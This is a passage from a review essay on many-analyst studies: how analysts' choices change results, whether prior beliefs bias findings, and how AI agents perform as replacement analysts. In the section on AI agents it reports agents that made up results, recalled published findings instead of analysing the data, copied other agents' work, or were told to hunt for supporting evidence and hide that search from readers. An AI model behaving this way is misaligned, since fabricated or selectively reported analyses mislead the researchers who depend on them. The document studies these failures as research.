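- Discrimination: do referees treat players differently because of their skin tone? Here the analyst has to adjust for other routes to a red card, such as playing in defence.
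- Prediction: which variables best explain red cards, and is skin tone one of them? The analyst keeps whatever improves the fit.
- Exploration: what can an unusual method turn up? Some teams saw themselves as part of a crowd and wanted to widen its range of findings.

A covariate that suits one interpretation of the question can distort the estimate under another. For example, goals scored may help predict red cards, but red cards also reduce goals, because a player who is sent off and then suspended has less time to score. Adjusting for goals would therefore distort an estimate of discrimination.

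The teams argued at the time about what the question meant. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) quote emails in which one team assumed that the organisers were asking about cards given solely because of skin tone. Another team refused to adjust for position, even after reviewers suggested it, because it thought that the data could not support causal claims and that for a description it doesn't matter why a player gets more cards.

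Most reports described a method without stating a research question, so Auspurg and Brüderl could not sort the teams from the reports alone. They chose the discrimination reading of the question and ran a multiverse analysis on it. Each model left age out or included it as a straight line or a curve, and did the same for height and for weight. Each model also left out the player's position or grouped it into 5 or 12 categories. It adjusted for club, country or neither, and included or ignored the share of matches won. These options combine to give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models.

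| | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Ten teams that clearly studied discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 | not given |
| 486 models of discrimination | 1.28 | 0.06 | 68% |

All 486 odds ratios were above 1. Adjusting for the player's club made the most difference, lowering the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. Auspurg and Brüderl conclude that rigorous research with a clear question gives much more consistent answers than the original project suggested. They add that Young and Stewart (2021) independently ran a multiverse analysis on the same data, with more types of model, and got a very similar distribution.

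The fall in standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.06 exaggerates how much a clear question helps. Two extreme estimates near 2.9 account for most of the 0.45, and the middle half of the 29 teams' estimates implies a standard deviation of only about 0.13. The standard deviation was 0.10 among the ten teams that clearly studied discrimination, so sharing a question seems to have brought real teams' estimates only a little closer together. Estimates from the 486 models vary even less, but these models are all logistic regressions from one team's list. They also leave out variation from coding errors and careless data preparation, an omission that Auspurg and Brüderl call probably the most serious limitation of their approach.

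The simplest of the 486 models adjusts only for the number of matches, so its estimate is descriptive, and it falls within the same narrow range as the rest. Confusing the descriptive question with the one about discrimination therefore can't have caused much of the spread. Reading the question as one about prediction or exploration is a more likely cause, because it led teams to use unsuitable covariates and odd methods. Fixing the question also hardly changed the share of significant results, so it didn't settle whether the effect was significant.

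Agreement among analysts also doesn't make their shared answer correct. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unmeasured variable would make the effect of skin tone on red cards statistically insignificant if it had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards. The data lack several variables that could plausibly do this, including the exact minutes each player spent on the field and how often he committed fouls. Auspurg and Brüderl found the effect in all of their own models, but they think it fairly likely that it would disappear if analysts could adjust for these variables.

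### Whether choosing the estimand is the analyst's job

One reply to Auspurg and Brüderl is that researchers rarely receive a precise question and that part of their work is turning a loose one into an estimand, so a study that did this for them would miss a real source of variation. Auspurg and Brüderl partly accept this, since many published articles never define exactly what they estimate. But they point out that a normal article at least makes clear whether its aim is descriptive, causal or exploratory, so the football project probably overstated the problem.

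It is also hard to write a question that everyone reads the same way. In the study of marriage and heart disease, Kowall and colleagues chose the verb "influence" to signal a causal question, but one team decided the question was not causal and did not adjust for any variables. Two analysts also widened the comparison group of married people living with their partner. One added people in registered partnerships, and the other added that group and married people living apart.

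If one team clearly states that it estimated a raw difference and another that it estimated discrimination, a reader can use both results, and the gap between them is not uncertainty about either quantity. Most of the football teams did not state in their reports which quantity they estimated. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether two teams answered different questions or got different answers to the same one, so the spread across readings of the question is part of the reader's uncertainty.

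### Mistakes, expertise and peer ratings

Kummerfeld and Jones put more of the blame on avoidable failings. They distinguish the big question that people care about from the precise question that an analyst can answer with the available data and methods. "Should doctors use this treatment?" is a big question. "Did patients at our hospital who received it have lower one-year mortality than those who did not?" is a precise one. They identify three pitfalls in many-analyst studies:

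- The big question is too vague to act on.
- The team never states its precise question in terms of the data and methods.
- The team lacks expertise in the topic, the data or the methods.

The second pitfall can produce an apparent contradiction even when everyone agrees on the broad question. Kummerfeld and Jones describe two papers that used the same data to ask how well genomic responses in mice mimic human inflammatory diseases. One concluded that the match was very good and the other that it was poor, but one group had analysed only a subset of the variables. Kummerfeld and Jones object to analysts being unclear about which precise question they have answered, not to there being several such questions.

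As evidence for the third pitfall, Kummerfeld and Jones sorted the football teams by how confident other analysts were in each team's approach. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.01 among teams with the top rating of 5 and 0.51 among teams rated 3 or lower. This is compatible with the earlier finding that ratings were almost unrelated to the odds ratios, because that correlation shows whether better-rated teams get higher estimates, not whether they get more similar ones.

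The contrast is less impressive than it looks, partly because one team considerably inflates the standard deviation of the lowest-rated group. That group must include the team that reported 2.93 with an upper limit of 78.66, because its upper limits vary too much to be explained otherwise. Peers may also give high ratings to familiar methods, and teams that use the same familiar method will tend to get similar results whether or not the method is right.

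Kummerfeld and Jones also point to a project by van Dongen and colleagues, in which experts used very different statistical approaches on two datasets and reached similar conclusions. The organisers avoided all three pitfalls, but they also picked simple questions and data well suited to answering them, so it's unclear from the project which of these conditions produced the agreement.

The larger studies give mixed support. In the finance project by Menkveld and colleagues, better-rated work varied somewhat less. But Breznau and colleagues report that greater methodological expertise did not reduce the variation among the immigration teams. Aczel and colleagues also collected peer ratings, but used them to examine the reanalysts' agreement with the original authors rather than with each other.

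Some teams in the football study told the organisers that they would never have submitted their analysis to a journal, and some knowingly used flawed methods because they were short of time or their computers overheated. Proper peer review would have stopped some of this work. But the ratings don't suggest that removing weak analyses would generally make the rest agree.

### One task, three times

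The most direct way to separate these explanations is to take choices away from the same teams one at a time. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) did this with 146 research teams in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*. The teams estimated how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the probability of working full-time among people of Mexican origin born in Mexico. DACA is a US programme that since 2012 has let some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children work legally. Each team that finished received $2,000 and co-authorship.

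In the first stage, the organisers told teams which survey to use and who was eligible, but left the research design open. In the second, they defined the eligible group and a comparison group exactly, and told teams to compare how employment changed in each after the programme began. This was partly a test of Auspurg and Brüderl's argument. In the third, they kept this design and gave teams a cleaned dataset with the two groups already marked.

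| | Free choice | Design fixed | Design fixed, data cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of estimates (percentage points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation of estimates (percentage points) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median standard error (percentage points) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | about 0 |
| Estimates significantly different from zero | 78% | 60% | 64% |

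(The interquartile ranges of the estimates give more weight to teams with smaller standard errors. The other rows count every team equally.)

Fixing the design made the samples far more alike, but the middle half of the estimates spread further apart. Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute this mainly to teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. They compared the definition of the eligible group in each team's code with the one they had prescribed. They put the share of exact matches at 20–25%, although their breakdown by research field adds up to 47 of 145 teams, or 32%. Many of the mismatches were small, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the rule required arrival before the 16th birthday. Four teams selected non-veterans instead of the required veterans, probably because they had misread the survey's codes.

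These count as errors here because the instructions gave a correct answer. Teams that matched the definition exactly were more likely to get estimates close to what most teams found in the third stage. The second stage shows that a precise question is not enough if analysts still have to build the dataset themselves. It doesn't refute Auspurg and Brüderl, because most teams did not carry out the design as written.

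The interquartile range fell from 4.0 to 2.4 points when teams were given cleaned data. Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that data cleaning is a major source of variation, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. None of their planned tests found a significant change in the variance of the estimates between stages, and extreme results kept the standard deviation at about 10 points throughout. Every team also did the stages in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the narrower range.

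Even in the third stage, estimates ranged from −81 to +65 percentage points. Effects of that size on full-time employment are hardly credible, so the most extreme estimates probably come from mistakes or results reported on the wrong scale. The rest of the spread has more ordinary sources. Across all three stages, the teams' 435 analyses used 333 different sets of covariates. In the third stage, the choice of estimation method, survey weights and type of standard error explained only 2% of the variance in the estimates, but 34% of the variance in whether they were significant.

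The remaining spread is about as large as the sampling error. Converting the interquartile ranges to standard deviations and dividing by the median standard error gives ratios of about 3.3, 2.1 and 1.0 for the three stages. Huntington-Klein and Portner warn that such a decline is not purely progress, because the prescribed design also shrank the samples, which raised the standard errors.

After each stage, the organisers randomly assigned two-thirds of the teams to review one another's work in pairs. This had no consistent effect on the results. Most teams chose not to revise, so the experiment provides little evidence about peer review that authors must satisfy before publishing.

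### Whether prior views steer the result

The DACA experiment also provides a rough check for bias. If teams pushed their results in a preferred direction, those with high estimates in one stage would tend to have high estimates in the next. The correlation was only 0.20 between the first two stages, 0.08 between the second and third, and 0.02 between the first and third. Outliers can hide a correlation, but these results show no sign of a strong bias that lasted across stages.

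Before any analysis, the organisers of the immigration project asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. Breznau and colleagues found that these attitudes explained almost none of the variation in results. However, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it increases support for social policies, while teams against it tended to find that it reduces support.

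After adjustment for discipline, experience and team size, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.085 (standard error 0.031), with both immigration and policy support measured in standard deviations. This is the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. About two-thirds of the gap came from combinations of five research design decisions. Almost all the teams that used the combinations producing large negative effects opposed immigration, and almost all those that used the combinations producing large positive effects supported it. Other participants, who reviewed the models without knowing whose they were, scored both groups' models lower than those of moderate teams.

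Borjas and Breznau say that the original regression missed this because it included the teams' design choices alongside their attitudes. Suppose, for example, that design A always gives an estimate of +0.05 and design B always gives −0.05. Eight of ten pro-immigration teams choose A, and eight of ten anti-immigration teams choose B.

| | Average estimate | Average among teams using A | Average among teams using B |
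|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration teams | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Anti-immigration teams | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The two groups differ by 0.06 overall, but they don't differ among teams with the same design. A regression that adjusts for design compares only teams with the same design, so it would show no effect of attitudes, even though attitudes drove the choice of design. Without that adjustment, the regression estimates the effect of attitudes on results by any route, whereas with it, the regression estimates only the effect that doesn't go through design.

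This can't be the whole explanation, because Breznau and colleagues also found no significant correlation between attitudes and results when they didn't adjust for design. The raw averages differ little, at +0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The gap becomes large only after adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau defend this adjustment by arguing that a researcher's training may shape both political views and methods, so sociologists should be compared with other sociologists. That is reasonable, but it makes the finding depend on a contestable choice, and only a few teams opposed immigration.

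The finding may also depend on a mistake. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but found that the coding of one variable had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they restored these data points, the effect was no longer significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero when they built the outcome and weighted the estimates as Breznau and colleagues had done in 2022.

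The evidence for ideological bias is therefore weak, though a correction that removes significance does not prove there is no bias. Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, bias accounts for little of the spread. Their regression on ideology, discipline, experience and team size explains about 7% of the variance in the estimates. Two groups can have a real difference in their averages even when estimates vary enormously within each group.

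### What an average across teams can repair

If single results are unreliable, one remedy is to combine many. Landy and colleagues (2020) proposed that many teams should routinely study the same question and pool their answers. Whether pooling works depends on why the answers differ.

Averaging the results doesn't resolve ambiguity in the question. In the marriage study, the relative risks were 0.76 for existing heart disease and 1.10 for new cases, and their average, 0.93, describes neither. An organiser has to sort the results by estimand first and average only within each group.

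Errors cancel in an average if they are as likely to raise a result as to lower it, and if none is too large. In the first stage of the DACA experiment, a few extreme results pulled the mean up to 5.3 points, above three-quarters of the teams' estimates, while the median was 3.0. A median protects against a few extreme values but not against a mistake that most teams share, which is why Auspurg and Brüderl object to pooling observational studies. If a field is full of badly specified models, they will dominate the average. In AI evaluations, many elicitation mistakes, such as a broken tool or a confusing prompt, mainly lower the score, so an average over teams would tend to understate what a model can do.

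Averaging the teams' results cancels bias only if opposing views balance. A City Journal article about the ideology study reports that half of the participating researchers wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones, and warns that a scientific consensus can itself be biased. But by Borjas and Breznau's estimates, if half the teams were pro-immigration and a tenth were anti-immigration, the overall average would be only about 0.008 higher than the average for moderate teams, which is less than a tenth of the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams.

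Averaging works best for defensible differences, because it stops one team's habits from determining the result. If competent teams' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and their choices are independent, the average of 25 teams has a standard deviation of 1 point. But averaging can't supply information missing from the data that all the teams share. None of the 29 teams analyzing the football data knew how many minutes each player had spent on the field, so the average of their results can't account for it either.

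## AI agents in place of human analysts

Many-analyst studies are slow and expensive. The DACA experiment spent about $290,000 on payments to teams alone, at $2,000 a team. Organisers also can't rerun a team with a different prior belief to see what changes, because people can't repeat a task as if for the first time. In 2026 several groups of researchers therefore tried replacing the teams with AI agents, which are language models in a scaffold that lets them read files, write and run analysis code, and report the results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, put 150 agents through three rounds of analysis for $1,558. They estimate that the human finance project their study was modelled on, by Menkveld and colleagues, used about $2.7 million worth of researchers' time.

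### Five thousand analyses under different instructions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a fixed estimand:

- The football data from Silberzahn and colleagues, with the hypothesis that dark-skinned players are more likely to get red cards. The estimand was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card.
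- A randomised trial of AI coding tools, with the hypothesis that AI assistance makes programmers slower. The estimand was the ratio of average working times with and without AI.
- The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, with the hypothesis that people who watch more TV news hold policy positions closer to their declared ideology. The estimand was a standardised regression coefficient.

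The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and two from the Qwen3 family. Each agent's prompt gave it one of five personas. The standard persona was neutral, the negative one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the positive one was already convinced of it but had to follow sound practice. The confirmation-seeking persona was told to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis it could defend. A stronger version of that persona was told to maximise the evidence by any means and not to disclose this in the report. The three datasets, four models and five personas made 60 combinations, and Bertran and colleagues ran each about 80 times, for a total of 4,946 runs.

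In pilot runs, some agents made up results, and others recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and reject invalid analyses. The auditor passed 3,303 runs (67%). The table gives the percentage it rejected.

| Underlying model | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong version |
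|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |

The auditor also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest overall rejection rate. Sonnet may have done better work, but a model may also be lenient towards methods it would have chosen itself, and these figures can't separate the two.

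The analyses that passed screening still disagreed. On the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Runs with the strong confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than runs with the negative persona, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the coding trial. Screening narrowed such gaps but did not close them. The underlying model also affected results, often substantially on the football data and the coding trial, even when the persona was the same.

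Most of the 34 to 66 points comes from instructing an agent to search for support, which is closer to requesting misconduct than to hiring an analyst with opinions. The difference between the negative and positive personas was modest, and it is the fairer comparison with honest human teams. The fixed estimands remove some, but not all, of the ambiguity that Auspurg and Brüderl blamed for the original football results, because each agent must still decide what to adjust for when estimating an "adjusted" difference.

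### Beliefs matter more when an agent can search

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found clear effects of belief even though they did not tell agents to look for evidence supporting the belief they were given. They gave each agent one paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The researchers ran 20 agents per belief on each of four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state.

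In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew over the following rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis, and again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to try 100 models, which may be why belief alone made less difference in their study.

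On the immigration question, the final gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. This is weak evidence that agents imitate people, because Auspurg and Brüderl dispute whether the human gap reflects ideology. A second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a human benchmark. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they were unrelated to people's attitudes, and agents with opposite beliefs still reported effects that differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data.

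Most of these analyses looked sound to reviewers. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). But the experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, not the 99 that the agent had left out.

### Chance in one agent and the habits of a model

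A human team normally analyses a dataset once, so nobody can tell how much of its result comes from lasting habits and how much from ideas it happened to have that week. An organiser can rerun the same agent with identical instructions, and any change in the result is run-to-run noise.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured this noise using records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The task was to combine 12 yearly files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate each department's reappointment rate, and regress that rate on the department's number of appointments. They ran each combination of six models, four temperatures and two prompt styles ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

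The results varied even at temperature zero. They fell into clusters, which suggests that the models processed the data in a few distinct ways. Some left out files or handled missing department names differently, and others broke sorting ties differently, which changed who counted as a first appointment. The slopes differed in sign and size, but most runs agreed with a human analyst that there was no significant relationship, and only a few would have led a reader to a different conclusion. The models wrote their code without seeing the data or checking the results, so an agent that can do both might vary less.

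In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares, and had them test whether six quantities had changed over time. The agents could explore the data and correct their own code. A hundred ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. For each quantity, Gao and Xiao identify the single choice that explains the most variance in the agents' estimates. That choice explains 95% of the variance for trading volume, 88% for the quoted spread and 62% for price impact, but only 14% to 21% for the other three. The table gives interquartile ranges in percentage points a year.

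| Quantity | All 150 agents | Agents that made the same choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 | absolute or signed values (measure of efficiency nearly tied) |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | logarithms or raw values |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | how to weight trades |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | dollars or shares |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 | logarithms or raw values |
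| Price impact | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59 | measure of impact |

(The last row leaves out six agents that used an unusual measure.)

The largest spread arose because the question asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed, without specifying how to measure volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of nearly 5%. Both can be right, because the value of the shares traded can rise while their number falls if share prices rise. Agents that chose the same measure hardly disagreed.

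The two models also tended to measure market efficiency differently. Of the 100 Sonnet agents, 87 used autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. Differences between the two models therefore account for about 69% of the variance in this choice, and differences between runs of Sonnet account for the remaining 31%.

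The spread also depends on which models the organiser uses. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents built on OpenAI models, 34 of them counted shares, and the interquartile range for trading volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. Nearly all of these agents interpreted the question the same way, even though it was no clearer than before.

Treating 150 runs of two models as 150 independent analysts would therefore be a mistake. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between models and 3 points between runs of one model, so that a single run has a standard deviation of 5. The average of 150 independent analysts with the same standard deviation would have a standard error of 0.4 points. The average of 75 runs from each of two models would have a standard error of 2.8 points, nearly all of it because there are only two models, so more runs would hardly reduce it.

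### Agents and human teams on the same trades

The most direct test of replacing human analysts with AI agents uses the finance project's data. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) ran a GPT-5.2 agent 158 times and compared its estimates with those of the 164 human teams. The table gives the range of the middle half of estimates (the interquartile range) and of the middle 80% (the 10th to the 90th percentile), in percentage points a year.

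| | Middle half, agents | Middle half, humans | Middle 80%, agents | Middle 80%, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realised spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Realised spread, clients | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

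Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents' estimates were much less spread out than the human analysts'. That holds for the middle 80% of estimates on five of the six questions, but the middle half was narrower on only three, equally wide on one and wider on two. So the agents differed mainly in producing fewer extreme results. The exception is the question about clients' use of market orders, where a tenth of the agents' runs reported growth of at least 120% a year. A share of orders can't keep growing at close to that rate for 17 years, so mistakes or unsuitable methods probably explain much of that spread.

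The agent and human distributions differed significantly on five of the six questions, but their medians were never more than about one percentage point a year apart. The agents were therefore a fairly good guide to the typical human answer, but on several questions they were a misleading guide to how much human teams disagree, and a reader could not have known in advance which questions those were.

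Unlike the human teams, the agents could not see the trades themselves, because the exchange's confidentiality terms barred sharing them with the language model. The model wrote its code from a description of the dataset, and Huang and colleagues ran that code locally. This may partly explain why the agents rarely removed outliers or dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day, which many human teams did.

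Results were similar for the immigration data, where about 80% of the human teams' analyses used methods that the agents also used. Miao and colleagues also introduce the m-value, which measures how extreme a result is compared with the agents' results, much as a p-value measures how extreme it is compared with results from chance alone. If the human results came from the same distribution as the agents', 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and it was 40% among the statistically significant human results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, but human results would also be extreme more often if people used a wider range of methods than the agents or made different mistakes.

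### Shared blind spots

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight trend line. In the human finance project, 58% of the teams instead averaged the relative change from one period to the next. GPT-5.2 also usually fitted trend lines on the original data, and three earlier OpenAI models made similar choices. Gao and Xiao note that some of this agreement may come from the instructions, since asking for an average change per year suggests a trend line.

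In this case, the method that the agents neglected has a known flaw. If a quantity falls from 10 to 5 and then returns to 10, the relative changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% even though the quantity has not changed overall. When a quantity can come close to zero, a single relative change can be enormous. Menkveld (2026) calls the absence of the human teams' extreme negative results a "benevolent" AI error because it undoes a bias. The agents may therefore have been closer to the truth than the human teams but, for the same reason, a poor guide to how much people disagree.

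Models can also share mistakes. In a test reported in *Taxi* (2026), a study of how to analyse large collections of agent logs, four models from three developers judged the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. All four were wrong about 574 of them. If each had erred independently at its own rate, all four would have been wrong about only 120.

Nearly half of the shared errors came from one software project. The code that the models flagged there does look exploitable, so the answer key may be wrong. Without that project, the models still shared 309 errors, compared with an expected 65. But the expected figure assumes that every warning is equally hard. Some warnings would probably fool people too, and no human group judged them for comparison. Agreement among four models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent opinions, but the test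 doesn't show whether similar training is the reason.

### Remembered answers

An agent that has read a famous many-analyst study might repeat its answer or copy its methods. Some agents in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs recalled the football findings, which shows that this can happen. Reading the full transcript catches an agent that reports a number without calculating it, but it is much harder to catch one that runs a real analysis and picks the method because it remembers what result that method gives.

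Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 had memorised *Nonstandard Errors* by giving it the first half of several paragraphs and asking it to complete them. It could not reproduce the originals. They acknowledge that a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it, and an early version of the article had been online since 2021. They also argue that any leakage would have made the agents more like the human teams, so the real differences could only be larger. This argument answers the leakage concern for their finding that agents and humans differ, but not for a study that found a close match and used it as evidence that agents can replace people.

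Using new data is a better safeguard against agents repeating published results. Gao and Xiao asked the finance questions about a different market and period, so the agents could not have reused the published estimates, though they could still have remembered the methods.

### An automated multiverse of 324 finance papers

Agents can also list and run the alternative analyses themselves, which makes a multiverse analysis feasible for a whole literature. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) did this for 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments, events such as a change in trading rules that affect some firms and not others.

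For each paper, agents obtained or rebuilt the data, tried to reproduce the main estimate, and listed the choices behind it, with a median of 26 per paper. Another agent then judged which options were defensible, chose the statistical test before anyone had seen an alternative result, and combined the options for the four to eight most important choices. This produced 62,409 analyses. An analysis counted as supporting a claim if its estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10.

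| Claims of a positive or negative effect | |
|---|---|
| Main estimates that the agents reproduced | 42% |
| Average share of analyses with the published sign | 68% |
| Average share of analyses that supported the claim | 25% |
| The same, for claims the agents reproduced | 41% |
| The same, for claims they did not reproduce | 14% |
| Claims that no analysis supported | 23% |

The 25% figure makes this literature look worse than the evidence warrants. The agents found the original data for only eight papers. They rebuilt the rest, mostly from recent versions of the databases, and for 77 papers they had to use a substitute for at least one source. When they failed to reproduce an estimate, the fault may have been in the rebuilt data or in their own work. The 41% figure for reproduced claims is more informative, but those claims may have been stronger to begin with.

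Support fell gradually as more choices changed. Among reproduced claims, the paper's own analysis still supported the claim in 81% of cases when redone with the agents' choice of statistical test. Support averaged 64% when one choice changed and 47% when three or more did. For 50 of the 306 claims (16%), a single choice decided the result, meaning that at least half of the analyses supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. The most influential choice was most often the definition of the outcome.

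These percentages also depend on which agent judges what is defensible. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao ran a similar process on ten management-journal papers, then had another company's model repeat it. The two models agreed on the overall verdict for six papers. For one of the others, the share of analyses that supported the claim was 0% with the first model and 38% with the second, because they chose different statistical tests. For another, the shares were 10% and 46%, because the second model never proposed an adjustment that the first had made in every analysis.

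The finance multiverse used only two models, both from Anthropic. If their standards were too strict or too lenient for all 324 papers alike, comparisons between papers would still be informative, but the overall level of support would not be.

### When agents are a good substitute

Agents are most useful when an organiser wants to change one thing and hold everything else constant. Miao and colleagues could assign beliefs to their agents, whereas Borjas and Breznau had to compare people who also differed in training and experience. An organiser can also use agents to test how much a published analysis depends on details it leaves out. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written description of one human team's football analysis and let them decide whatever it left unspecified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the missing details hardly mattered in that case.

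Agents are less suited to studying how analysts respond to one another. Gao and Xiao report that feedback reduced the spread among the human finance teams by 47% over four stages. Written reviews barely changed the spread among their agents, although 42% of the agents switched measures. After the agents saw five highly rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that settled on the same measure, apparently through imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without proper isolation, some agents found and copied other agents' work.

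Cheap analysis also makes it easier to mislead readers. One of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted its 100 models for about $1.68, so a person who wants a particular result can afford to keep running agents until one produces it. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data. Readers could then spot a biased instruction, but they still couldn't tell if a researcher had run a neutral prompt fifty more times without reporting those runs.

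A few human teams can reveal much about what the agents leave out. Among the human finance teams, 58% averaged relative changes, a method that none of the 150 agents used. Five human teams picked at random would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that used it.

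## AI evaluation scores when one choice changes

Many-analyst studies have mostly dealt with people, markets and brain scans. Much of the evidence on AI evaluations comes from simpler experiments, in which one group changes a single choice, keeps the model the same and measures how much the score changes. Researchers have done this at all three stages of an evaluation: running the model, scoring its work and analysing the scores.

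### The layout of a prompt

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing or whether a colon followed the word "Answer". On one task, this changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from that year, by 76 percentage points. A layout that gave one model a high score often didn't do so for another, so part of the effect depended on the combination of the model and the analyst's choice of layout. Sclar and colleagues recommended that evaluators report the range of scores over several plausible layouts.

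The 76-point difference is the largest they found, so it is a poor guide to the difference on a typical task. Results from 2026 are mixed. Noël ranked four small models using 36 wordings of the prompt, and the rankings were nearly unrelated to one another. In Messing's data from a safety benchmark, however, the wording by itself hardly affected the average score. With the newest models, which often take many actions to complete a task, analysts can also vary the scaffold, which controls what the model can remember from one action to the next.

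### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the benchmark's official scaffold. OpenAI attributed the low score to the scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). After every action, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning, the text in which it works things out before it acts. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

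OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests, but the benchmark's organiser later found a similar effect with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The table gives scores on the semi-private set of games, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026.

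| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The Provider Adapter scored higher without spending more. At maximum effort, its run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run.

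The two best-known scores, 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, differ in effort as well as scaffold. At the same effort, changing the scaffold changes the score by 36 points (maximum) or 45 points (high).

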